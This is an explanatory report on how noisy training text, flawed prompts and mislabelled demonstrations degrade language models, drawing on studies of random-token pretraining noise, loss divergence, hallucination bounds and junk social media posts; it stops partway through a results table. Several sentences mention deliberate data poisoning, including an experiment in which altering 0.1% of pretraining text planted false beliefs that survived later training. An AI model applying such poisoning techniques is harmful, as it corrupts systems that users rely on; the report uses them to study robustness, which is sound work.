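# How noise in training data, user input and prompt examples makes language models fail

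## What counts as noise, and where does it enter a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Repeating these steps lets it write an essay, answer a question or sort documents into categories. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models.

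A language model depends on the enormous collection of text its developer trains it on and, later, on what a user types. Noise is the general name for flaws in any of this text. Examples include a web page of garbled characters in the training data, a misspelt question, and a worked example with the wrong answer.

### How a model learns, in training and from a prompt

Training begins with pretraining, which the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as learning about language and the world by predicting tokens in vast amounts of text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit of a model's input and output. A University of Washington lecture explains that developers usually build the list of possible tokens by repeatedly merging the pairs that most often occur together. Common words tend to become single tokens, while a rare or misspelt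 word breaks into several.

At each position in the training text, the training software compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows. The penalty for a poor prediction is the next-token loss:

loss = −log p(the token that actually comes next)

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, 0.7 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The software averages these losses over many tokens and adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the average.

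The formula doesn't test whether the text is true, or even whether it is language. If a page in the collection puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then "Rome" counts as the correct next token. Pure gibberish differs in that the model can't learn to predict it. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, made gibberish by drawing tokens at random from a list of 50,304. The best possible prediction for such text gives every token the same tiny probability, so the loss on it stays at about 10.8 however long the training goes on.

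Pretraining is the first of three stages. Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and after that on pairs of responses that people have ranked. The data in these later stages can also contain flaws, but the discussion of training noise here covers only the pretraining text.

A user gives the trained model a prompt, which is text for the model to continue. Almost any task can take this form. To find out whether a film review is favourable, Jurafsky and Martin suggest ending the prompt just before the verdict, then comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The more probable word is the answer.

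The user may also put demonstrations in the prompt, which are inputs paired with answers. In-context learning means picking up a task from demonstrations, with no change to the model's weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the idea famous with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with as many as fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100.

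A model's zero-shot answer is the one it gives with instructions but no demonstrations. It is the baseline for judging the effect of bad demonstrations in the rest of this report. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the comparison explicit by treating one model as two classifiers. The first, f₀(x), uses only the instructions and the input x. The second, f(x; S), also uses a set S of demonstrations. If both give the same answer for a review, the demonstrations did not change the answer, whether they were good or bad.

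Jurafsky and Martin think that demonstrations in a prompt help mainly by showing the task and the form the answer should take, and they cite work in which demonstrations with incorrect answers still improved results. So we can't assume that a wrong demonstration will do harm.

### The three entry points

The division of noise into pretraining noise, input noise and label noise comes from *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The paper also argues that larger models are less robust than smaller ones only when training noise and prompt noise occur together.

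**Pretraining noise** is random, false, harmful or low-quality text in the pretraining collection. Much of it looks mundane. Guo and colleagues used a second model to separate the cleaner from the noisier pages of FineWeb, a large public collection of web text. One of the noisier pages lists the codes and address of an Indian bank branch, then switches to a line about credit scores and easy approval. Another advertises a casino in Sheffield as an event venue and ends in unrelated boilerplate in several languages. A model can learn very little from either page, although neither is gibberish and the bank codes may be accurate.

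Developers filter out many such pages, but some always remain. Automatic filters can mistake rare, useful documents for junk, so a stricter filter also removes knowledge of unusual subjects. Exhaustively cleaning a web-sized collection would also take too much computation.

**Input noise** is an unintended flaw in what the user supplies. It is either a typing error, which damages the wording, or a skewed sample, which is a set of correct cases that does not represent the population the question is about. Someone who pastes in thirty reviews from a page of complaints and asks whether the public likes a film has supplied a skewed sample, even if the reviews contain no mistakes.

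Users' prompts are often flawed. In *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to check 500 messages that real users had sent to chatbots. It found typing errors, grammatical mistakes or material unrelated to the question in more than 40% of them. The share with typing errors alone must be lower, and the count depends on GPT-4's judgement, but the result still shows that developers cannot assume prompts will be clean.

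**Label noise** consists of wrong answers, called labels, in a prompt's demonstrations. Labels that are systematically swapped, such as "negative" wherever "positive" belongs, are called flipped labels.

### One prompt in four versions

A single example can carry these distinctions. Suppose that a user wants to sort film reviews and writes a prompt with 16 demonstrations, the number that Shi and colleagues used in their own experiments on film reviews and other short texts. Shortened, the prompt looks like this:

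> Decide whether each film review is positive or negative.
>
> Review: A warm, funny film with a perfect ending. Verdict: positive
>
> Review: I want my two hours back. Verdict: negative
>
> (fourteen more reviews, each with its verdict)
>
> Review: Slow to start, but I left the cinema happy. Verdict:

The model's task is to supply the last word, which should be "positive". The next table sets this clean prompt beside three spoiled ones.

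| Version | One demonstration | Another demonstration | All 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A warm, funny film with a perfect ending. → positive | I want my two hours back. → negative | 8 positive, 8 negative; all correct |
| Typing errors | A wram, funy film with a perfcet ending. → positive | I wnat my two huors back. → negative | 8 positive, 8 negative; all correct |
| Skewed sample | A warm, funny film with a perfect ending. → positive | My children laughed from start to finish. → positive | 14 positive, 2 negative; all correct |
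| Flipped labels | A warm, funny film with a perfect ending. → negative | I want my two hours back. → positive | 8 positive, 8 negative; all wrong |

A human reader spots the typing errors at once and can usually correct them, but a model has trouble earlier, when the text is split into tokens. Wang and colleagues point out that a corrupted word may split into several tokens that bear little relation to the original. The errors can also appear in the last review, which the model has to judge, where they obscure the question but leave the demonstrations unchanged.

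Checking the demonstrations one at a time would not reveal the problem with the skewed version, because every verdict in it is right. If about half of all reviews are favourable, a prompt in which 14 of 16 are favourable misrepresents how often each answer should occur. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), a study of models that take pictures as well as text, the researchers gave each label an equal share of the demonstrations whenever they could, so that a shift in the overall mix of answers would not be mistaken for learning. Equal numbers of labels don't rule out every skew. Sixteen reviews of children's cartoons, eight favourable and eight unfavourable, would still be a poor sample for someone who wants to sort reviews of horror films.

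Flipped labels can't be detected by counting the verdicts, since there are still eight of each, but someone who reads the reviews will notice them. Comparison with the zero-shot answer helps separate the harm done by a lack of useful information from the harm done by misleading information. *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (2026) reports both on five tasks about peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Removing the demonstrations lowered macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every category equal weight, by 0.223 on average, and flipping their labels lowered it by 0.432. Flipping the labels tended to do more harm than removing the demonstrations, but in three pairings of a model with a task it did slightly less. These results may not carry over to film reviews, where a model's zero-shot answer is probably much more reliable.

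### Random or systematic, accident or attack

Noise can be random or systematic. Random noise has no pattern, as when someone accidentally hits a neighbouring key or a tired assistant occasionally mislabels a review. Systematic noise follows a pattern. Software that turns scanned pages into text, for example, tends to confuse the same look-alike characters repeatedly.

The distinction matters most for labels. If someone flips 8 of the 16 verdicts at random, the labels agree with the truth half the time and therefore carry no information about it. If someone flips all 16, the labels carry as much information as they did in the clean prompt, but in reverse. A model that followed the flipped pattern perfectly would get every new review wrong, while a model unaffected by the demonstrations would do as well as it does zero-shot. For the systematic case, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*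 uses a fixed rule that replaces each label with another. The rule swaps "positive" and "negative" for reviews, and for a task with three possible answers it replaces each label with the next and the last with the first.

Researchers can use the same term for different kinds of noise. Shi and colleagues, for example, treat label noise in their mathematics as random error that averages out to zero, but in their experiments they flip a growing share of the labels, up to all of them. Evidence about one kind of noise does not necessarily apply to the other.

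The subject here is accidental noise, not deliberate attacks. An attacker may plant false pages on the web in the hope that a developer will collect them, or search for the one misspelling that makes a particular model fail. Attackers look for the worst case, so the damage they cause is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary typing error, which can fall anywhere. Shi and colleagues describe label noise in terms of adversarial examples and misleading instructions, but flipped labels are included here because they can also arise by accident. Somebody who confuses the codes 0 and 1 in a spreadsheet will flip every label. When researchers corrupt text on purpose, as nearly all the experiments on this subject require, they are usually imitating such accidents under controlled conditions.

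### How long each kind of noise lasts

Whatever a model learns from pretraining noise is stored in its weights. Every user gets the same weights, so any resulting flaw affects them all, though it may appear only in response to certain questions. The flaw remains until the developer changes the weights or replaces the model.

According to Jurafsky and Martin, prompting changes only the context and the network's temporary activity, so noise in a prompt doesn't alter the weights or carry over to the next conversation. Within a conversation, it can keep affecting responses because earlier text remains in the context. When Wang and colleagues placed one irrelevant exchange before exam questions, as though the user had forgotten to clear the chat, the performance of ChatGPT-3.5, now an old model, fell by 3.8%. It fell by 7.5% when they pasted the irrelevant text into the question itself.

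Noise in a system prompt is a case in between. Companies that build products on a language model usually write a system prompt, a standing instruction that the software places, unseen, before whatever each user types. If the film-review prompt with its flipped labels went into a system prompt, every customer's conversation would start with the same 16 wrong verdicts. The model's weights would be unchanged, so the company could fix the problem by editing the prompt.

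### What it means for two noises to interact

Since pretraining noise is always present to some degree, a misspelt or mislabelled prompt never meets a perfectly clean model. That raises the question of whether two noises together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Answering it takes four measurements: one with neither noise, one with each noise alone, and one with both. Here is an invented set:

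| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Loss against clean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | – |
| Noise A only | 80 | 10 |
| Noise B only | 85 | 5 |
| Both | 70 | 20 |

(Loss here means lost accuracy, and has nothing to do with the next-token loss of training.) The interaction is the sum of the two separate losses minus the joint loss:

interaction = (10 + 5) − 20 = −5

A negative interaction means that the noises are superadditive, so together they reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses. If accuracy with both noises had been 78%, the joint loss would have been 12 points and the interaction +3, which is subadditive. An interaction of zero means that the joint loss equals the sum of the separate losses.

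Whether two kinds of noise interact under this definition depends on the scale. As error rates, the same four results are 10% clean, 20% with noise A, 15% with noise B and 30% with both. In percentage points, the effect is superadditive, because A and B add 10 and 5 points separately but 20 together. In ratios, there is no interaction, because A multiplies the error rate by 2, B multiplies it by 1.5, and both together multiply it by 3, the product of the two.

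Scores can also hit a floor. On a balanced task with two possible answers, guessing gets 50% right. Suppose that each of two noises alone cuts accuracy from 90% to 60%. The separate losses add up to 60 points, but if the two noises together reduce the model to guessing, it loses only 40, and the interaction is +20. The noises look subadditive because there was so little accuracy left to lose. Flipped labels are the exception, since a model that follows them can score well below 50%.

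## What does random garbage in the training text do?

The simplest pretraining noise is meaningless text. Web crawlers pick it up when they decode a page with the wrong character set, run into a site's defences against crawling, or reach a site that nobody maintains. Two groups of researchers have trained language models on clean text mixed with artificial garbage. In one group's experiments the garbage made almost no difference, even when it was a fifth of the text, but in the other's it sometimes ruined the training.

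### A very small rise in loss

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from scratch with 124 million weights each. The clean text was OpenWebText, about 8 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. To imitate garbage, the researchers drew tokens at random from GPT-2's list of about 50,000. They made roughly 100 tokens more frequent than the rest because the gibberish they had found on real websites also repeated some tokens often.

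Researchers trained four models, one on clean text alone and the others on text with 1%, 5% and 20% noise, then measured each model's next-token loss on clean text that none had seen. The loss was 0.2% higher with 5% noise than without noise, and about 1% higher with 20%. If the clean model's loss is 2.9, a 1% rise means the typical probability of the right token falls from 5.5% to 5.3%. Training remained stable, and the loss kept falling throughout.

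Some of this small rise comes from training on less clean text. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so a model with 20% noise in its data trained on a fifth less clean text than the model with none. When Ru and colleagues compared models that had trained on equal amounts of clean text, the gap shrank.

These experiments are better evidence that the damage is small than that it is exactly 0.2%, because each setting was run only once and a difference that small could be due to chance. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, had the same doubt about a relative difference nearly twice as large. A common safeguard had lowered the loss of a model he was training from 3.692 to 3.678, and he asked whether the improvement was real or just the result of randomness in training. On scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, the noisy models of Ru and colleagues even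 had a lower loss than the clean one. The researchers suggest that a little noise may make a model more robust, but single runs can't rule out chance. The difference was also small in a larger model with 774 million weights, whose loss after 100,000 steps was 2.83 with 5% noise and 2.82 without.

### Why gibberish barely moves the optimum

Ru and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of the training data. Each sample comes from the noise, Pⁿ, with probability α and from the clean text, Pᶜ, with probability 1 − α. The mixture is then

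Pᵐ = αPⁿ + (1 − α)Pᶜ

They assume that the two sources never overlap, so a stretch of gibberish never occurs in clean text and a stretch of clean text never occurs in the noise. Under this assumption the loss splits neatly in two:

loss on the mixture = α × loss on noise + (1 − α) × loss on clean text

In principle, a model trained on both ordinary text and garbage could predict each as well as if the other did not exist, because garbage elsewhere in the collection provides no evidence about which word follows "a warm, funny". The two kinds of text compete only for the model's limited capacity.

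Fitting gibberish can do little to lower the total loss. Suppose a change to the weights would raise the loss on clean text by 0.01. If 5% of the text is noise, the change lowers the total loss only if it cuts the loss on noise by more than 0.19 (0.95 × 0.01 / 0.05). If 20% is noise, it has to cut it by more than 0.04. But the loss on completely random tokens can't fall below the floor of about 10.8 mentioned earlier. Once a model has reached that floor, giving up more accuracy on real text can't lower the total loss.

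The formal version of the argument uses probabilities. Let p_c and p_n be the typical probabilities that a model trained on clean text gives to the right token in clean text and in noise, so that its two losses are −log p_c and −log p_n. Training on the mixture lowers p_c by some amount ε and raises p_n by ε/k. Here k is a price: the probability that the model gives up on clean text for each unit it gains on noise. Ru and colleagues prove that no such exchange lowers the total loss if

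α ≤ k·p_n / (p_c + k·p_n)

For p_c = 0.055 and p_n = 0.00002, which correspond to losses of 2.9 and 10.8, this condition holds at 5% noise if k is at least about 145, and at 20% noise if k is at least about 690. Above the threshold, an exchange can lower the total loss. But when α is below one third and k is large enough, an exchange of size ε ≥ 3η raises it, where η = αp_c − (1 − α)k·p_n.

In their own runs, Ru and colleagues found that k was well above 1. But the proof's lower bound for k includes the rise in clean loss, which is what they want to explain. The proposition is therefore more useful for showing how the effect can be small than for predicting its size. It also compares only the best possible models for each mixture. As they acknowledge, it leaves out the training process, which can go wrong before reaching those models.

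### The drop in accuracy belongs to a different noise

A higher loss matters to users only if the model becomes worse at something they want. Ru and colleagues tested this by freezing each model and training a small classifier to sort texts using the model's internal numbers. Two of the four tasks used film reviews, one used customer reviews and one used newsgroup posts. The classifier was either linear, meaning it could only take a weighted sum of the numbers, or a small neural network, which can combine them in more complicated ways.

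| Noise in the training text | Average accuracy, linear (%) | Average accuracy, small network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16 | 71.02 |
| 1% random | 71.28 | 71.55 |
| 5% random | 71.13 | 70.93 |
| 20% random | 71.26 | 71.26 |
| 5% Gaussian | 69.78 | 71.08 |

The averages for 20% noise seem to contain a small error, since the four scores behind them average 71.21 and 71.46. Either way, accuracy does not fall as random noise increases from 0% to 20%.

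Only the last row shows a clear drop. Gaussian noise follows a bell curve, and Ru and colleagues centred theirs on the middle of the token list, so about 2,000 of the 50,000 tokens made up nearly all of it. A model can learn to predict such noise fairly well, with a lowest possible loss of about 7.6, compared with roughly 10.8 for tokens drawn evenly from the whole list. The proposition implies that more predictable noise should raise the loss on clean text less, and the model trained with Gaussian noise had a lower clean loss than the one trained with 5% random noise. Yet its accuracy with a linear classifier was 1.4 points below that of the clean model.

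That result suggests that a model shouldn't be judged by its loss alone, and Ru and colleagues use it to motivate a repair method. But it comes from one model, and more than half of the drop comes from a single task, sorting film reviews into five grades. The drop disappears when the small network is used as the classifier, so the useful information was apparently still in the model, in a form that a linear classifier could not fully use.

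### How garbage can wreck a training run

Training sometimes fails before it produces a finished model. In loss divergence, the model's prediction error rises and does not come back down. The developer then has to stop training, deal with the cause and restart, often from an earlier copy of the weights. The failed model never reaches users, so the harm is mainly wasted time and computation, which is expensive for a large model.

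In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) looked for this failure in models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights. They trained the models on part of the training text for Meta's Llama 4 models, with random noise added. Because the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights, can change how a run turns out, they trained 20 models per setting and counted how many diverged. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps in a row, which excluded brief spikes.

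None of the 20 runs on clean text diverged at any model size. Some runs on noisy text did, and chance played a large part. Of four example runs with 15% noise that differed only in their random seed, two diverged.

Training was more likely to diverge when the noise was drawn from fewer different tokens. Real garbage often draws on a small set. Hash codes, for instance, which are strings such as 4f2a9c1e0d that software uses to identify files, contain only digits and a few letters. In a model with 540 million weights and 55% noise, Zhang and colleagues drew the noise from lists of 5, 50, 500, 5,000 or 50,000 tokens, or from all 200,000. It hardly mattered which five tokens were on the shortest list, even when some lists held tokens that occurred millions of times in the clean text and others held tokens that never did.

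The researchers scattered noise inside each document by either overwriting real tokens with noise tokens or inserting noise tokens between the real ones. A 1,000-token document needs about 1,222 inserted tokens to reach 55% noise. Insertion caused more divergence, even though it keeps every real token.

Zhang and colleagues then used the most damaging combination, five tokens and insertion, to study model size. Larger models diverged more often, mainly because they were deeper. Depth is the number of layers a model processes text through, and width is how many numbers represent each token in each layer. Quadrupling the width of a 10-layer model had little effect on the divergence rate, but increasing the depth from 5 to 35 layers raised it substantially, even though the deepest model had fewer weights than the widest. With only 5% noise, the 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs.

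That 15% is 3 runs out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Taken alone, the difference from 0 out of 20 on clean text could be luck. The evidence that depth has an effect is that, across many settings, divergence became more common with more layers and with more noise.

Some models divide their layers into "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. These models diverged about as often as ordinary ones, although one might expect an expert that receives a lot of garbage to become unstable. Even among the stable runs of the 540-million-weight model, those with more noise had a higher loss on clean tokens.

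### Telling noise from a high learning rate

A developer whose training run has diverged needs to know whether to clean the data or change a setting such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Zhang and colleagues found that divergence caused by noisy data and divergence caused by the learning rate produce different patterns in the model's attention logits.

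Attention is the part of a layer that gathers information from other tokens. For each token i the model computes a list of numbers called a query, qᵢ, and for each token j that it can draw on, a list called a key, kⱼ. The attention logit multiplies the two lists, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the lists' length, d:

zᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The softmax function turns the logits into weights that add up to 1. Logits of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so both tokens contribute, but logits of 200 and 100 give practically all the weight to the first token. Earlier research had found that this all-or-nothing attention destabilises training and that a high learning rate can cause it.

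To compare the causes, Zhang and colleagues trained one group of models with 540 million weights on clean text, with learning rates from 0.0325 to 0.0525. They trained another group of the same size on text with 30% to 70% noise, at a fixed learning rate of 0.0185. They chose these ranges so that similar shares of runs would diverge in both groups. At step 1,000, when the earliest divergence occurred, they recorded the largest attention logit in each run.

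On clean text, divergence appeared in settings where the largest logit exceeded about 4,000. With noisy text the threshold was about 1,800, and the logits never reached 4,000, even at noise levels where every run diverged. So if a run diverges with a largest logit between 1,800 and 4,000, noisy data is the likelier cause, while a value above 4,000 suggests the learning rate is the cause. The weights also help distinguish the two causes, because they grew with the learning rate but not with the share of noise.

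The same two thresholds held in models with 1.5 and 2.8 billion weights and in a mixture-of-experts model. They describe settings as a whole, so a particular run can exceed its threshold without diverging. They also depend on the time of measurement. The earlier research on learning rates put the threshold at 10,000, measured at step 2,000 of a longer training schedule. A developer would have to recalibrate both numbers for a different kind of run.

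Zhang and colleagues also prevented the failure with QK-layernorm, a step that rescales queries and keys before the model multiplies them. The logits had grown because the queries and keys had grown larger, not because they had become more alike. QK-layernorm removed every divergence, even at 70% noise, where all 20 runs had failed without it. This suggests that oversized logits help cause the failure. It also means that the divergence rates apply to models without QK-layernorm.

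### Why the two experiments came out differently

The experiments differ in nearly every respect that could matter.

| | Ru and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Different noise tokens | About 50,000 | 5 in most experiments, up to 200,000 |
| Place of the noise | After the clean text | Inside every document |
| Share of noise | 1% to 20% | 5% to 70% |
| Layers | 12 in the main models | 5 to 35 |
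| Peak learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.0185, before adjustment for width |
| Runs per setting | 1 | 20 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the type of noise, because the earlier study drew its tokens from the whole list. Their own experiments support this, since long lists caused less divergence than short ones. But Ru and colleagues report in their appendix that they appended the noise to the end of the training set, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe them as injecting random tokens into clean text. Ru and colleagues used nanoGPT, which in its standard form reads stretches of text from random places in the file. Used that way, it would have spread the garbage throughout training, but almost every stretch of 1,024 tokens would have been either entirely real or entirely garbage.

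Noise scattered within documents changes the prediction task. If someone inserts stray tokens into "a warm, funny film", either a comma or garbage may follow "a warm". The best predictor therefore assigns some probability to garbage at every position, and the context for each real word is also damaged. The proposition about the optimum assumes that clean text and noise never overlap, so it doesn't cover this case. Neither group compared garbage in blocks with garbage scattered through documents, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement comes from placement.

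The learning rates are closer than they look in the table. Zhang and colleagues used a method that normally reduces the rate for most weights in proportion to the model's width. For their 540-million-weight model, the reduced rate would be about 0.0046, still nearly eight times the rate in the GPT-2 experiments. In the runs comparing noise types and model sizes, they kept the rate close to its peak after the warm-up to imitate the early part of a much longer training run. Larger steps probably make training less tolerant of further disturbance, but the researchers did not repeat the noisy runs at a lower rate.

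Depth may explain why the main GPT-2 models were stable. The closest comparison, a 10-layer model with 540 million weights, did not diverge in any of 20 runs with 30% of the most damaging noise. A 12-layer model with at most 20% of a milder noise should be even safer. Depth is less able to explain why the 774-million-weight model was stable, because the standard GPT-2 of that size has 36 layers, about as many as the model that diverged in 15% of runs at the same 5% noise. But Ru and colleagues trained it on noisy text only once, and a single run with a 15% risk of divergence would probably succeed.

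## What does a model learn from false, harmful or poor text?

False claims, insults and trivial social media posts are made of ordinary sentences, unlike random tokens, which contain no pattern worth learning. A model that predicts ordinary sentences well will also learn to predict the false, insulting and trivial ones. The resulting failures include repeating a myth and answering a question without working it out.

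### Repeating popular mistakes

The next-token loss rewards a model for matching its training text, mistakes included. Suppose that, of many passages about how long a goldfish remembers things, 60% give the answer as a few seconds, which is a myth, and 40% give it as months, which is right. If each answer is a single token, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 1.42, so training pushes it towards the myth. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model that matches the passages will give the myth every time.

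*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models for this kind of imitation with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions covered health, law, finance, politics and other subjects. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models usually do better on language tasks. Lin and colleagues had expected this if the false answers came from the training text, since a model that imitates human writing better also imitates its myths better. The evidence is indirect, because they tested existing models and did not train any on text with the myths removed. They also chose questions that invite mistakes, so the 58% does not measure truthfulness in everyday use.

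These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, date from 2021 or earlier. Lin and colleagues suggested that training models to do something other than imitate web text would help more than making them larger. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the training stages after pretraining reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Obscure errors are probably more likely to survive those stages, because the people who rank a model's responses are less likely to notice them.

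### False answers from error-free text

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models would hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, even if their training text contained no errors. For an example of hallucination, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their proof compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors. A language model can take the test if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of possible valid statements, then

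error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often statements above the threshold appear in the training text and in the model's own output. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. So a well-calibrated model that can't tell valid statements from errors must sometimes write errors.

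For example, a model can't work out a birthday that never appeared in its training text, because no pattern connects a person with a date. To estimate how often such birthdays come up, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing, in which the share of training examples that appear exactly once approximates the chance that the next example will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The 20% is an estimate of how many birthdays the model never saw, so the ones it gets wrong needn't be the ones that appeared once.

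With s for the share that appear once and N for the number of training examples, the full bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. For s = 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of about 18% with 100 million examples, but only about 8% with one million. Kalai and Vempala had derived a related bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). In its basic form that bound weakens as the training collection grows, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that it eventually guarantees nothing, unless one adds an assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts.

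These proofs assume error-free training text, and Kalai and colleagues expect real text to produce more errors. They don't regard hallucination as inevitable, since a system could answer from a fixed database and otherwise reply "I don't know". But developers have little reason to build such a system when the benchmarks they compete on reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

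Asking the same question several times can help show whether a model copied a false answer from its training text or guessed it. A copied myth should come back in much the same form, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave a different birthday each time. This test isn't conclusive, because a model can also make the same wrong guess repeatedly.

### Useless facts slow the learning of useful ones

Accurate, well-written text can still interfere with what a model learns. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because they had generated the facts themselves, they could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. GPT-2 models stored about 2 bits per weight when trained on each fact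 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per weight when trained on each fact 100 times.

Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven eighths of the training text junk: biographies in the same style, about people from a separate pool of 100 million. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, so training took eight times as long. Yet the models stored as little as one twentieth of the useful information they had stored without junk. For a model with 100 million weights, that is a drop from about 100 million bits to 5 million.

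| Training text | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful information stored (no junk, 100 appearances = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 1 |
| 7/8 varied junk | 100 | 0.05 |
| 7/8 varied junk | 300 | 0.33 |
| 7/8 varied junk | 600 | 0.67 |
| 7/8 varied junk | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| 7/8 repetitive junk | 100 | 1 |
| 7/8 varied junk, useful text marked | 100 | 0.5 |
| 7/8 varied junk, useful text marked | 300 | 1 |

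The junk slowed the learning of useful facts but didn't fill up the models' memory. In the settings for which Allen-Zhu and Li give a figure, a person from the junk pool appeared 0.2 times or less on average, so most never appeared and the models learned almost nothing about them. Repeating the useful facts more often made up for much of the loss, but the run with 1,000 appearances of each took 80 times as long as the one without junk. When the junk described only 1,000 people, over and over, it did no harm, presumably because the models soon learned those biographies and had little left to learn from them.

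The last two rows of the table show the effect of putting a special token before each useful biography. A developer could do something similar by starting every Wikipedia paragraph with "wikipedia.org". The model can learn from the training text that facts after a certain marker are worth storing, so developers don't have to specify which sources are good.

The marker's effect may also help explain why well-formed junk can do more damage than gibberish. Ru and colleagues' proof that random tokens do little harm assumed that noise and clean text never overlap. But a useless biography looks just like a useful one unless the model already recognises the name, and a marker makes the two easy to separate. Allen-Zhu and Li also used far more junk and counted facts instead of measuring loss, so the difference in damage may have other causes.

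### How small a dose can matter?

Models repeat errors from their training text. Kalai and colleagues cite studies showing this, including one by Alber and colleagues (2025) on medical falsehoods. The percentage of false text is a poor guide to the danger, because a tiny share of a huge collection can hold many copies of the same claim. In a collection of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is 10 million tokens, enough to repeat a 50-token falsehood 200,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed only 1,000 appearances of a fact to store it at full capacity. Whether a model asserts the falsehood also depends on how often other pages contradict it.

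*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which deliberately changing just 0.1% of the pretraining text planted false beliefs and other unwanted behaviour that survived later training. The same amount of accidental falsehood would probably have less effect.

Mathematicians have studied the effect of even a single false example in a game called language generation in the limit. An opponent secretly picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known collection of languages. The opponent reveals the language's strings one at a time, and an algorithm must eventually produce only new strings from the same language. In the noisy version, the opponent can include strings that don't belong.

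Suppose the collection contains two languages, the even numbers and the multiples of 3, and the opponent reveals 6 and then 4. If all the examples are genuine, the language must be the even numbers, and any new even number is a safe answer. If one example may be false, it could be the 4, so only new multiples of 6 are safe. More examples would soon resolve the doubt here, but in other collections one false string can cause longer delays. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, prove that there is a collection for which an algorithm can always succeed by a fixed deadline if every string is genuine. With one false string, no algorithm can guarantee success by a deadline that holds for every order of the examples, even if each language has its own deadline.

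Li and Zhang also prove that with deadlines of these kinds, any larger finite number of false strings is no worse than one. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang had shown that without a deadline, each additional false string can make generation impossible for some further collection. These results are about worst cases. Li and Zhang's proof needs an uncountable collection, one with too many languages to fit even in an infinite list, because earlier work had shown that generation remains possible for every countable collection when the noise is finite. Developers therefore can't use the theorem to estimate how much harm one false web page will do.

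### Junk posts and skipped reasoning

Xing and colleagues' own experiment used ordinary social media posts, with no attacker involved. They gave finished models further next-token training, called continued pretraining, rather than training any model from scratch. In a full pretraining collection, the same posts would be mixed with far more text of other kinds.

The researchers selected junk posts from a million public posts on Twitter/X. These had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens. The researchers trained four models on these posts, then gave each one brief instruction tuning, which normally follows pretraining. The next table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, as the share of junk in the posts increased.

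| Test | Before | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions, with step-by-step reasoning (% right) | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding and combining information in long texts (% right) | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
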